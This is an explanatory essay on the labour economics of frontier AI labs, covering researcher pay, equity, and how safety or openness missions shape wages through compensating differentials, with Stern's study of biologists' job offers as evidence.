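# How safety and openness missions affect where AI researchers work and what they are paid

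## The market for frontier AI researchers and the missions labs advertise

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known. Perhaps a few hundred to a few thousand people in the world can design these models and run their training at the highest level. The labs compete for these researchers with money and computing power, and most also compete with a mission, meaning a purpose beyond profit that an employer states publicly and uses in recruiting. The mission is usually safety (building AI that does not cause a disaster) or openness (sharing research, code or whole models with outsiders).

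Labour economists have long studied whether people accept less money for work they believe in, mostly among charity staff, public servants and academic scientists. AI researchers are an unusual case because their pay is enormous, there are few employers, and some of those employers warn that their own product could be catastrophic for humanity.

### Why the people are scarce

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies have that many. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring frenzy, says labs are paying for a "recipe": how big to make the model, how to mix the data, what order to train in and which tricks matter. People learn this by watching expensive runs fail, not from textbooks. One recruiter in the report estimates that 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive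 stage of training. A recruiter inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recalls a 2024 target list of a few hundred names. These are recruiters' guesses about one country, but American labs face the same bottleneck, because researchers need experience to get near a big run and can only get that experience by working on one.

Researchers who leave a lab also take its know-how with them. A hire is therefore worth more to a lab than the work they will do, because a competitor could have hired them instead. The business commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that labs bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, so top pay is closer to an insurance premium than to a wage.

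The premium for researchers is small next to the hardware bill. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, put the AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025 and expected $650 billion for 2026. A researcher on $75 million a year would cost about a hundredth of one per cent of the larger figure. Sanders and Schneier still think such pay is money badly spent, because the evidence on scientific publishing favours large teams over lone stars. They may be right about science in general, but a lab can have reason to pay these salaries without believing in lone geniuses, if it believes that someone who has already seen a training run go wrong will save it from repeating the mistake.

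### How the labs pay them

AI researchers are paid mainly in salary, bonuses and equity, which is shares in the company or options to buy them at a fixed price. Equity usually vests over several years, meaning that the employee gradually comes to own it, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Start-up contracts usually also have a "cliff", which makes a new hire wait a year before the first quarter of the grant vests (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI cut that wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company told staff that it wanted new hires to take risks. The change also means that someone can try OpenAI for a few months and leave with some equity.

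Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the labs arrange sales in which investors or the company itself buy stock from staff. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, about $11 million each on average, and over 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Hodl FM. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion more at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), which again cites unnamed people.

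Staff stand to gain more from a stock-market listing. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its staff could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). OpenAI's finance chief has told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

### How much they pay

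AI specialists were already expensive in the mid-2010s. The DeepLearning.AI article *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff costs were then about $345,000 per employee. It also cites pay packages above $700,000 for top engineers around 2023.

In July 2025, Meta started hiring for a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to press reports collected in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, packages ran as high as $300 million over four years, and far more of the money was liquid than at rivals paying in slow-vesting options. Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple, got hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down an offer that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined a few months later. Sanders and Schneier mention another reported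 offer of $250 million over four years to the co-founder of a small start-up. All of these figures come from press reports, and neither Meta nor the recruits have published a contract.

Meta disputes some of these figures. The most famous, a $100 million signing bonus, spread because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making such offers, and Altman was not a neutral source. According to 宁明亮Seerning, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann backed Altman up, while Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) adds that Meta's technology chief and the recruits also denied the claim. Stone also called the Journal's description of the Tulloch offer inaccurate.

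The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A package worth $100 million if the recruit stays for years and Meta's share price holds up is very different from $100 million paid on the first day. Nine-figure totals look likely for a few people, but nine-figure signing bonuses look doubtful.

Company filings provide better evidence for 2026 than leaks, because a company must disclose its finances to list in the United States. Anthropic's amended filing shows $1.7 billion in staff costs for the third quarter, which Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates as $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. About $1.1 billion of the quarter's total was stock, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. The average covers all 5,300 employees, including lawyers and salespeople, so leading researchers presumably get much more.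 Anthropic can afford this because its revenue per employee is $6.6 million, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

Even $1.3 million understates what many of these people have gained, because accountants generally value a stock grant on the day the company makes it and ignore later price changes. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, found in the filings that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion units of other equity. The shares listed at $83, so each option was worth about $80. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives the staff's combined stake as $232 billion. That averages around $44 million per person, but the stakes are far from equal. An outside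 estimate in Cameron's article puts about 600 early employees above $100 million and up to 2,800 above $10 million.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The best figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which saw financial data that OpenAI had shown to investors. In that data, stock pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, this average was about 34 times what big technology companies typically paid before they went public, and total stock pay equaled 46% of OpenAI's revenue. Salaries and bonuses are additional, and CTech mentions one-time awards of several million dollars to some researchers and engineers. 钟 puts pay for senior researchers at Google DeepMind at $500,000 to $2 million a year but does not give a source for the range.

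### What the labs say they are for

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

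OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's stated mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is so similar that few readers would be able to tell the two apart.

Other labs advertise more specific missions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, meaning a very capable assistant that serves each person's own goals. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and promised to shield the work from commercial pressure by selling nothing until it has built that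 product. Thinking Machines Lab launched in 2025, promising to publish papers and code often because science is better when people share it. Reflection AI, another American start-up, says it is building frontier models that anyone can have.

Some labs recruit on safety and some on openness, and these goals can conflict. An open lab might publish its research, release its code, or release a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Labs also argue about what to call open. Sanders and Schneier point out that critics dispute calling Meta's Llama models "open source", and they contrast Llama with Apertus, a Swiss public model whose makers released the data and the development process as well as the code and weights.

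Publishing a paper on how to make models safer serves both openness and safety, but the two goals can conflict when a lab releases the weights of a very capable model. The lab cannot take the weights back, and anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away, so researchers who worry about misuse consider the release reckless. Others worry more about a few companies controlling the technology. They think it is dangerous to keep the weights secret, and they see outside inspection as a kind of safety. The same release can therefore attract some idealistic researchers and repel others. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

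### What else draws researchers

Mission is one of many things researchers consider when choosing where to work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that top researchers say they also care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built, and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Status and ambition matter too. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in 2026, she said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Good colleagues are another draw, and Anthropic's filing emphasizes the talent of its small staff.

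Axios found that some researchers also hope to get rich by acquiring equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing, and that some want to make their money before AI automates their own jobs. When Anthropic let employees sell shares in early 2026, they sold less than investors were reportedly ready to buy. 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for the listing.

Labs with missions tend to offer high pay and plenty of chips too, which makes it hard to measure what researchers would give up to work for a mission. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, studied about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Before generative AI took off in late 2022, high pay and good benefits went together mainly at the largest listed firms, while smaller firms more often offered benefits in place of pay. Since then that difference has shrunk, and firms of all sizes increasingly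 offer both. The benefits were things like remote work and parental leave, and most of the employers were very unlike frontier labs. Still, the reason for the pattern readily applies to labs, because a very productive company can afford to offer high pay along with other attractions.

Anthropic shows how hard it can be to separate researchers' commitment to a mission from their financial motives. A researcher who joined in early 2026 got a safety mission, a leading model to work on and stock in a company whose value was rising quickly. In February of that year Anthropic was planning a staff share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). By November Kabir was writing of a potential $1.5 trillion listing. Someone who turned down $2 million in cash elsewhere for $1 million of Anthropic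 stock in February would have seemed to be making a large sacrifice for the sake of safety. By the listing the stock would have been worth around $4 million on paper, if its price had kept pace with the valuation. The choice alone is not enough to tell whether that person was an idealist, a good investor or, quite possibly, both.

A mission can also strengthen the financial incentive to join a lab. If it attracts strong researchers, they build better models, the lab's valuation rises, and the next recruit has a financial reason to come as well. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about new people joining for the money rather than the mission. If he finds it hard to tell why recruits joined, it will be even harder for outsiders to infer their motives from data on job moves.

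Three questions remain, and the answers could differ even for a single lab. Does a mission lead researchers to work somewhere they otherwise would not have? Does it lower what the lab has to pay them? And can a lab attract recruits and save on pay without doing what it promised?

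## How a mission the worker values changes the wage

Economists typically use the idea of compensating differentials to work out whether a mission lowers what a lab has to pay. A compensating differential is the difference in pay that makes up for a good or bad feature of a job. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people compare jobs as whole packages. A job that is dirtier, riskier or less respectable than another has to pay more to attract the same worker, while a more pleasant one can pay less.

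Adam Smith thought opera singers earned so much because the public looked down on their profession. If the prejudice faded, he argued, more people would take up singing and the pay would drop. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024), which studies jobs that people consider immoral, quotes the passage. A mission that researchers admire should, by contrast, lower pay, because more of them will want the job.

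### Pay as part of a package

Rosen (1987), in *The theory of equalizing differences*, gave the idea its modern form. He treated the worker as both selling labour and buying the features of the job, so the wage is the payment for the labour minus the price of those features. Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, sets out Rosen's simplest case, a choice between clean and dirty workplaces. The same reasoning applies to a choice between labs with and without a mission.

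Suppose a researcher can earn w₀ a year elsewhere, the mission lab offers w, and the researcher would give up at most m a year for the mission. The researcher takes the mission job if w + m is greater than w₀. The lowest acceptable wage, called the reservation wage, is therefore w₀ − m. Someone with a $2 million offer elsewhere who values the mission at $300,000 a year will accept anything above $1.7 million. The value of m varies from person to person and can be negative. A researcher who thinks it reckless to release the weights of powerful models would want extra pay to work at a lab that does so.

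Employers also choose whether to pursue a mission. In Rosen's example, a firm keeps its workplace clean only if this saves more in wages than it costs. A lab that delivers on a safety mission might delay a profitable release to run more tests, and an open lab might publish something a rival can use. If this costs $200,000 per researcher and saves $300,000 in pay, even an owner who doesn't care about the mission should pursue it. Labs where the mission costs less than it saves will tend to adopt it, and the rest will pay higher wages instead.

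Rosen assumed that workers know the conditions of the jobs they accept. That is reasonable for dust in the air, but much less so for a lab's commitment to safety. A lab could therefore pay lower wages to workers who value that commitment without following through on it.

Similar jobs can also pay differently for reasons unrelated to how attractive they are. Williams describes a study by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, who found that American doctors earned about 32% more than dentists. Four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools, but the two professions should have been about equally popular if the extra money had only made up for the drawbacks of being a doctor. Friedman and Kuznets blamed the American Medical Association for limiting the number of doctors. A lab that turns away plenty of equally good applicants is probably also paying more than it needs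 to, so its wages are a poor guide to how much pay its staff would give up to work there.

### The least willing person sets the wage

In a simple example, 100 equally able researchers can each earn $2 million a year elsewhere. The value they place on a lab's mission is spread evenly from nothing to 50% of that pay, and the lab has to offer everyone the same wage. If it wants 20 people, it can hire the 20 who value the mission most. Of those, the person who values it least still values it at about 40% of pay, so the lab can pay about 40% less than its rivals. If it needs 80 people, it has to attract someone who values the mission at only 10% of pay, so it can pay only 10% less.

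| Researchers hired | Mission discount | Pay per researcher | Total saving on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | $1.2 million | $16 million |
| 50 | 25% | $1.5 million | $25 million |
| 80 | 10% | $1.8 million | $16 million |

Economists use the term "marginal hire" for the least willing person the lab must attract. That person's preferences determine everyone's wage, so the discount shrinks as the lab grows. The lab with 80 researchers saves no more in total than the lab with 20. It saves $12 million because its 60 extra researchers each accept $200,000 below the market rate, but it spends the same amount giving the first 20 a raise of $600,000 each.

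The researchers who care most about the mission gain a lot from this. At the larger lab, someone who would have given up $1 million a year for the mission gives up only $200,000, so an outsider who judged their commitment by their pay would badly underestimate it. The wage gap measures how much the marginal hire cares, and the founders and early staff may care far more.

As the lab grows, it also hires researchers who value the mission less. The average value of the mission is 45% of pay among the 20 keenest researchers and 30% among the 80 keenest. *Workers' Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors* (Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer, 2025) assumes the same even spread of motivation in a model of employers such as nursing homes. In that model, when the employer with the mission raises its wage, it attracts less motivated workers, and its service gets worse because quality depends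 on how much the staff care. Dario Amodei's reported worry about people joining Anthropic for the money is a version of this problem.

The example may be too pessimistic about a growing lab, for two reasons. The first is that the number of people who value the mission can grow too. If that number quadruples along with the lab, the marginal hire values the mission as much as before. Public alarm about AI could increase the number for a safety lab, and so could a lab persuading students that its work matters.

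Leading researchers also negotiate their pay individually. A lab that knew exactly how much each recruit valued the mission could offer each of them their reservation wage, the lowest they would accept, and keep the whole benefit. But labs don't know this, and recruits have reason to mention rival offers and hide their enthusiasm for the mission. Staff also compare pay, and paying the most devoted people the least may make them less devoted. Individual bargaining probably lets a lab keep somewhat more of the benefit than the table suggests, but far from all of it.

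The example also assumes that people value the mission as a percentage of their pay, but they might value it at a fixed sum. A mission worth $1 million a year is half of a $2 million package and 1% of a $100 million one. In that case, a mission could have a large effect on ordinary research staff and almost none on the few people with the largest offers. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these two cases, because rich people tend to give up more money for things they like, including pleasant jobs. Someone who already has $50 million may not much mind turning down another $50 million.

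### When the mission makes the lab more productive

Staff enjoy the mission and the lab pays for it, but it may also help the lab do better work. If it does, some of the gain can go to researchers as higher pay.

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, modeled how pay changes when firms let their researchers publish and choose their own projects. He gave two reasons why a profit-seeking firm might do so. Scientists may have a taste for science, meaning they want to take part in their field and get credit from their peers, so they accept lower pay. Publishing may also be a "ticket of admission" to the scientific community, which gives the firm earlier access to other people's discoveries and makes its research more productive. This productivity gain can raise pay instead if researchers can bargain for a share.

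In Stern's model, a researcher of ability γ produces β₀γ at a firm that does not do open science. Such firms compete for researchers, so they pay the full β₀γ. Let S be 1 if a firm does open science and 0 if it does not. Openness is worth αₛγ to the researcher and adds βₛγ to what the researcher produces. The researcher bargains for a share φ of that extra output, where φ is between 0 and 1. Pay is then:

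w = β₀γ + Sγ(φβₛ − αₛ)

At an open firm, the researcher gives up αₛγ in pay for the pleasure of doing science and gets back φβₛγ as a share of the extra output. Overall, pay falls if αₛ is larger than φβₛ and rises if αₛ is smaller.

If a researcher has an ability of 2, and β₀ is $1 million, αₛ is $200,000 and βₛ is $300,000, a closed firm pays $2 million. An open firm pays $1.9 million if the researcher gets half of the productivity gain, and $2.14 million if the researcher gets nine-tenths of it. Openness can therefore lower or raise pay even when the researcher likes publishing just as much.

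The share φ depends on how easily each side could find someone else. A researcher with offers from several open firms can demand more, and so can one who would be hard to replace. Since frontier labs compete for very few people, φ may well be high there. An open lab could then pay more than a closed one, even though its researchers would have accepted much lower pay to be able to publish.

The firm's own decision follows from the same quantities. Its profit from a researcher is:

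γ(β₀ + βₛS) − w − δS

Here δ is the fixed cost of openness, such as conference travel or staff who vet papers. If the firm becomes open, output rises by βₛγ, pay changes by γ(φβₛ − αₛ) and the firm spends δ. Subtracting the change in pay and the fixed cost from the extra output shows that openness is profitable when:

γ[(1 − φ)βₛ + αₛ] > δ

The firm keeps the part of the productivity gain that the researcher does not win in bargaining, and it also saves on pay because the researcher enjoys the work. (Stern's working paper prints a minus sign before αₛ in this condition, which looks like a misprint because his profit and wage equations imply a plus, and the next equation has one.) If the researcher gets half of the productivity gain, the left-hand side in the example is $700,000, so the firm should adopt open science if it costs less than that.

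The condition is easier to meet when γ is high, so firms that expect to hire very able researchers are more likely to be open. Stern ties the benefits to ability because science gives most of its credit to whoever makes a discovery first. The best researchers win most of these races, so they gain more from being allowed to compete, and their reputations give the firm better access to outside research.

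This makes it misleading to compare average pay at different firms. With the numbers above and a fixed cost of $350,000, firms adopt open science if they expect to hire researchers with an ability above 1. An open firm whose researchers have an ability of 2 pays them $1.9 million each, while a closed firm whose researchers have an ability of 0.5 pays $500,000. Openness lowers each researcher's pay at the open firm by $100,000, but an outsider comparing the two firms might conclude that it nearly quadruples pay. To see the reduction, the outsider would need to know what a closed firm would have offered the same person. Stern later made this comparison using biologists' job offers.

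Researchers studying compensating differentials have struggled with this problem for decades. Williams cites a 1980 review by Charles Brown, who found clear support for the theory in some studies and "an uncomfortable number of exceptions" in others. The usual explanation for the exceptions was that able people give up some potential pay for better working conditions, so good jobs and high pay go together in the data. This is plausible, but it means that a simple comparison of wages can rarely disprove the theory.

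Applying Stern's model to AI requires some care. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, points out that the taste for science may be partly ambition. Publishing builds a public record that helps a researcher get the next job, so they might accept lower pay now in return for higher pay later. Stern also assumed that researchers of the same ability have the same taste for openness, so his model has no marginal hire and no wage discount that shrinks as the firm grows.

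The costs of openness also differ. A frontier lab that publishes its training methods may lose far more to competitors than it spends on conferences, and the loss may be largest for its best researchers' best ideas. βₛ could then be negative, and the lab should publish only if the savings on pay cover the loss.

### Matching researchers with missions they share

A mission can also change how a lab pays people and how hard they work. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, studied employers who cannot see how much effort a worker puts in. Such an employer normally pays a bonus for success, but a worker who cares about the result needs a smaller one because success is already a reward.

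In this model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort, e, is the probability that it succeeds. The worker dislikes effort e as much as losing e²/2 in pay, so each additional unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus b and personal satisfaction worth θ. The worker's best choice of effort is therefore b + θ, so a dollar's worth of satisfaction raises effort as much as a dollar of bonus.

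Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer and the worker has no good alternative job. For a worker who cares only about money, the employer's best bonus is 0.3, and the project succeeds 30% of the time. If the worker also gets satisfaction worth 0.2 from success, the best bonus falls to 0.2 and the chance of success rises to 40%.

When the worker has very good outside offers, however, the employer has to match them. Besley and Ghatak show that the bonus then equals what the outside market requires minus θ, and effort depends only on the outside market. The motivated worker still costs less than an unmotivated one but no longer works harder. AI researchers with offers from several labs seem much closer to this case. If Meta raises its offers, a lab with a mission has to raise its own, and the discount stays the same in dollars but becomes a smaller fraction of pay.

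Besley and Ghatak were especially interested in missions that differ without either being better. Their model has two kinds of mission employer and two kinds of motivated worker, each of whom gets more satisfaction from one of the missions, as well as ordinary firms and workers who care only about money. If workers and employers can freely change partners, the only stable outcome is that everyone is matched with their own type. Otherwise, some worker and some employer could both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

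If researchers can move to labs whose missions they share, every lab needs less incentive pay, but this works only if the missions differ. When several labs all promise to benefit humanity, the promise gives a researcher little reason to prefer any of them. Safety and openness missions meet this condition quite well, because researchers disagree about whether it is more dangerous to release a model's weights or to keep them secret.

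Competition between employers lets workers find missions that suit them better, which reduces the need for bonuses, but it also improves workers' alternatives, which drives bonuses up. Besley and Ghatak think the second effect explains why American non-profit hospitals tied their managers' pay more closely to financial results as their markets became more competitive.

An employer can also adjust the mission. If the worker and the employer want different things, a compromise raises the worker's motivation and lets the employer pay a smaller bonus, but hiring someone who already agrees with the employer works better. One drawback of well-matched staff is that they resist change. A profit-seeking firm adopts any innovation that makes more money, whereas a mission employer has to consider whether the innovation will demoralise its staff. A safety lab that found a lucrative but slightly reckless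 new product would face this problem. Some employers will be tempted to change the mission after using it to recruit people, and Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees could help protect it.

### When several labs offer the same mission

Suppose a researcher is worth $5 million a year to any lab and values a safety mission at $1 million a year. If only one lab has such a mission, it can hire the researcher for slightly over $4 million, because rivals without the mission can bid no more than $5 million. If a second lab offers an equally convincing safety mission, competition between the two will raise the pay to $5 million, and the researcher will no longer give up any pay to work for a lab with that mission.

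A lab can hire a researcher for less than a rival offers if the researcher values its mission more. If the second lab offers $5 million, and the researcher values the first lab's mission at $1 million and the second's at $700,000, the first lab can win with just over $4.7 million. The $300,000 discount is the difference in value to the researcher between the best mission and the next best. A lab can therefore raise a rival's wage bill by announcing a similar mission, if researchers believe the announcement.

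In Stern's model, researchers bargain for a share of the extra output, but the firm keeps the whole benefit of their taste for science. That makes sense if open firms are rare. If many open labs were competing for a researcher, the researcher could probably bargain for much of that benefit too.

Competition between employers with missions reduces the wage discount less when workers are plentiful. Barigozzi and colleagues assume their model has more than enough workers to staff both employers. If both adopt a mission, both still pay less than two ordinary firms would, because they only need to attract the marginal worker from outside the sector. In the example with 100 researchers, two labs with the same mission that each want 20 people need the 40 keenest, so the discount is 30%. Four such labs need 80, so the discount is 10%, the same as for a single lab four times the size.

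Even then, two employers with missions make exactly the same profit in the model as two without, because competition for customers forces them to pass the wage savings on to those customers. Their workers are better off despite the lower pay, because they value the mission more than the money they lose.

Labs are short of leading researchers, so the bidding war probably better describes the top of the market. Plentiful labour may better describe junior research posts, which attract many capable applicants. The same mission could then save a lab money on its junior staff but not on its leading researchers.

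*Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2019) models a non-profit and a for-profit employer competing for workers whose ability and motivation they cannot observe. In the model, competition for the most able workers raises everyone's pay. If the non-profit is at a commercial disadvantage, it pays less than its rival, partly because its staff accept lower pay and partly because it attracts fewer of the most able workers. If it has a commercial advantage, it may pay less or more, depending on whether its staff's willingness to accept lower pay outweighs the higher pay that its more able workers command.

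Anthropic's high revenue per employee suggests that it belongs with the employers that have an advantage, even though it is not a non-profit. Its high average pay is therefore equally compatible with a staff who care a great deal about safety and a staff who do not.

### Join a dangerous lab or stay out

The analysis so far expresses the value of a mission as a sum of money and leaves out why a researcher cares about it. The reason matters most when the researcher thinks a lab is dangerous.

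A person with a consequentialist motive cares about the difference their work makes, so they compare what would happen if they took a job with what would happen if they did not. Schneider and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to limit the harm from tobacco or guns. That person may be able to do a lot of good inside the industry by designing safer products or making the marketing more responsible. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a lab is careless might join it to improve its safety tests, especially if the lab would otherwise hire someone who cared less. The researcher might even accept lower pay than the lab's other staff.

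A person with a non-consequentialist motive wants to take part in good work or avoid bad work, even if their choice doesn't change the outcome. Schneider and colleagues model this as a dislike of the job that grows with how immoral it seems and how much the worker minds. The dislike is just as strong if someone else would have done the job anyway. Such a researcher avoids the dangerous lab unless the pay is high enough to make up for it. If enough researchers feel this way, the lab has to pay more than its rivals, and its jobs go to the people least bothered by the danger.

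Consequentialists will not always join, though, because their choice depends on what they expect it to change. If a lab could replace a junior engineer within a week, that engineer's refusal would slow it down by almost nothing, so any improvement the engineer made from the inside would be a gain. But one of the few people who can lead a large training run might make the lab somewhat more careful and much faster by joining, or delay it by months by refusing. A consequentialist could therefore reasonably advise the junior engineer to join and the senior researcher to stay out.

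The two motives also lead to different choices about labs that people admire. Someone who wants to be part of a careful lab will give up pay to work there, even if it already has excellent staff. A consequentialist has little reason to accept less money if the job would otherwise go to someone equally careful and talented. There may be more to fix at a worse lab, and a very high salary can fund other people's safety research. Besley and Ghatak note that donating to a cause is likely to be an imperfect substitute for working on it. A $100 million salary makes donating more attractive, however.

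Most people presumably want both to avoid doing harmful work and to reduce the harm it causes. Schneider and colleagues tried to separate these motives in laboratory labour markets, where people with stronger moral concerns tended to avoid harmful work even when taking it would have let them reduce the harm. Among AI researchers, the same fear of the technology could lead one person to join a frontier lab and another to refuse every offer from one. A count of the worried researchers at each lab would therefore be hard to interpret unless we also knew what they thought they could change by working there.

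## What scientists give up in pay for freedom to publish

The closest evidence on openness comes from biology. In the late 1990s, employers of research biologists differed widely in their attitudes to publishing. The biotechnology firm Genentech ran its research much like a university department, while an executive at another firm asked, "why should I let my people publish?" Stern surveyed biologists who were choosing between jobs to find out whether the more open employers paid less.

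### Comparing offers to the same person

Comparing average pay at open and closed firms doesn't show how much pay scientists give up for freedom to publish, because abler scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. The usual remedies don't work well either. Controlling for education doesn't help when everyone has a PhD. Following people who change jobs removes differences in ability, but people often move because their old job was a bad match or because they have become more valuable, and either could raise their pay.

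Stern's solution was to compare job offers made to the same person, since many young scientists hold several at once. Differences in salary between those offers are more likely to come from the jobs than from the person.

A strong biologist might have two offers of $80,000 from open firms and one of $100,000 from a closed firm, while a weaker biologist might have one offer of $48,000 from an open firm and two of $60,000 from closed firms. Each would give up 20% of their pay by choosing an open firm. But the average open offer is about $69,000 and the average closed offer is about $73,000. The gap is only 5% because the strong biologist received most of the open offers.

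Stern removed this distortion by estimating an equation of the form:

ln(wᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + θPᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the salary in offer j to person i, and Pᵢⱼ is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it does not. The term aᵢ captures anything that raises or lowers all of person i's offers, and εᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder. If θ is −0.27, a job that allows publishing pays e^−0.27, or 76%, of what one that does not would pay the same person.

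Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern collected data on 223 job offers made to 107 biologists. Most were finishing postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that follow a PhD. He kept the 66 biologists with at least two research offers, which left 166 offers. The salary analysis covers the 123 offers with a reported salary, which averaged about $62,000.

| Comparison | Estimate of θ | Standard error | Pay in open jobs |
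|---|---|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | 0.03 | 0.18 | 3% higher |
| Offers to the same person | −0.27 | 0.11 | 24% lower |
| Same person, allowing for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 | 0.10 | 21% lower |
| Same person, also allowing for type of employer | −0.18 | 0.10 | 16% lower |
| Same person, same allowances, non-academic jobs only | −0.14 | 0.08 | 13% lower |

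When Stern compared all the offers without accounting for who received them, permission to publish made almost no difference to pay. Among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less, or roughly $15,000 a year at the average salary. A biologist three-quarters of the way up the pay ranking got offers nearly 40% higher than those of the biologist in the middle. With gaps that large between people, even a modest tendency for better scientists to get offers that allowed publishing could hide the lower pay.

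### An estimate from about ten closed jobs

The headline figure makes the estimate look much stronger than it is. Stern knew whether publishing was allowed for 116 of the offers, and 91% of those allowed it, so only about ten did not. Scientists whose offers all allowed publishing provide no direct information about how much pay they would give up for it. The estimate therefore depends on about ten people at most, and on whatever else was unusual about the jobs they were offered that didn't allow publishing. If two or three of those firms paid extra because they were in an unpopular city or in a hurry to hire, the estimate could be badly wrong.

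Even if nothing like that happened, the standard errors are large enough that the discount for all jobs could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 38%. For non-academic jobs, which are the relevant ones for a company deciding whether to be open, the range is from a 26% discount to a 2% premium. Part of the all-jobs discount comes from comparing universities with companies, which differ in many ways besides publishing.

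Stern's other measures of scientific freedom varied more between offers, so they are somewhat more informative. Just under half of the jobs let people continue their existing research, and those jobs paid the same person 22% less. When he controlled for promotion prospects, stock options and type of employer, the gap fell to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. Jobs with stronger incentives to publish also paid less, including outside universities.

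But jobs that offer one kind of freedom often offer the others too. When Stern put all the measures into one equation, the estimate for permission to publish shrank to −0.06, with a standard error of 0.11, while the estimate for continuing one's own research stayed large. His data therefore support a pay discount for scientific freedom in general better than one for permission to publish.

The explanation based on ability fits some measures better than others. If it is right, comparing offers made to the same person should increase the estimated discount for publication incentives, as it did for permission to publish. Instead, the estimate roughly halved, from −0.13 to −0.07 for each step on a five-point scale. This doesn't refute the explanation, but it is a reason not to treat the change of sign for permission to publish as proof.

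The biologists' rankings of their offers suggest, as the salaries do, that the best-paying employers often did not provide scientific freedom. Of the 53 people who ranked their offers, 26 put the best-paid job first for career advancement, but only 16 put it first for freedom to choose projects.

Stern published a revised version in 2004, with 164 offers to the same number of people as in the working paper. According to Williams, the estimate for permission to publish was −0.19 after allowing for other job features, which is a pay discount of somewhat under a fifth. This is close to the working paper's more cautious estimates. Stern also checked whether closed firms were making generous offers that nobody took seriously. Accepted and rejected offers looked similar, as did offers to people with one offer and people with several. These checks address some objections to the method, but they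 don't make up for the shortage of closed jobs in the data.

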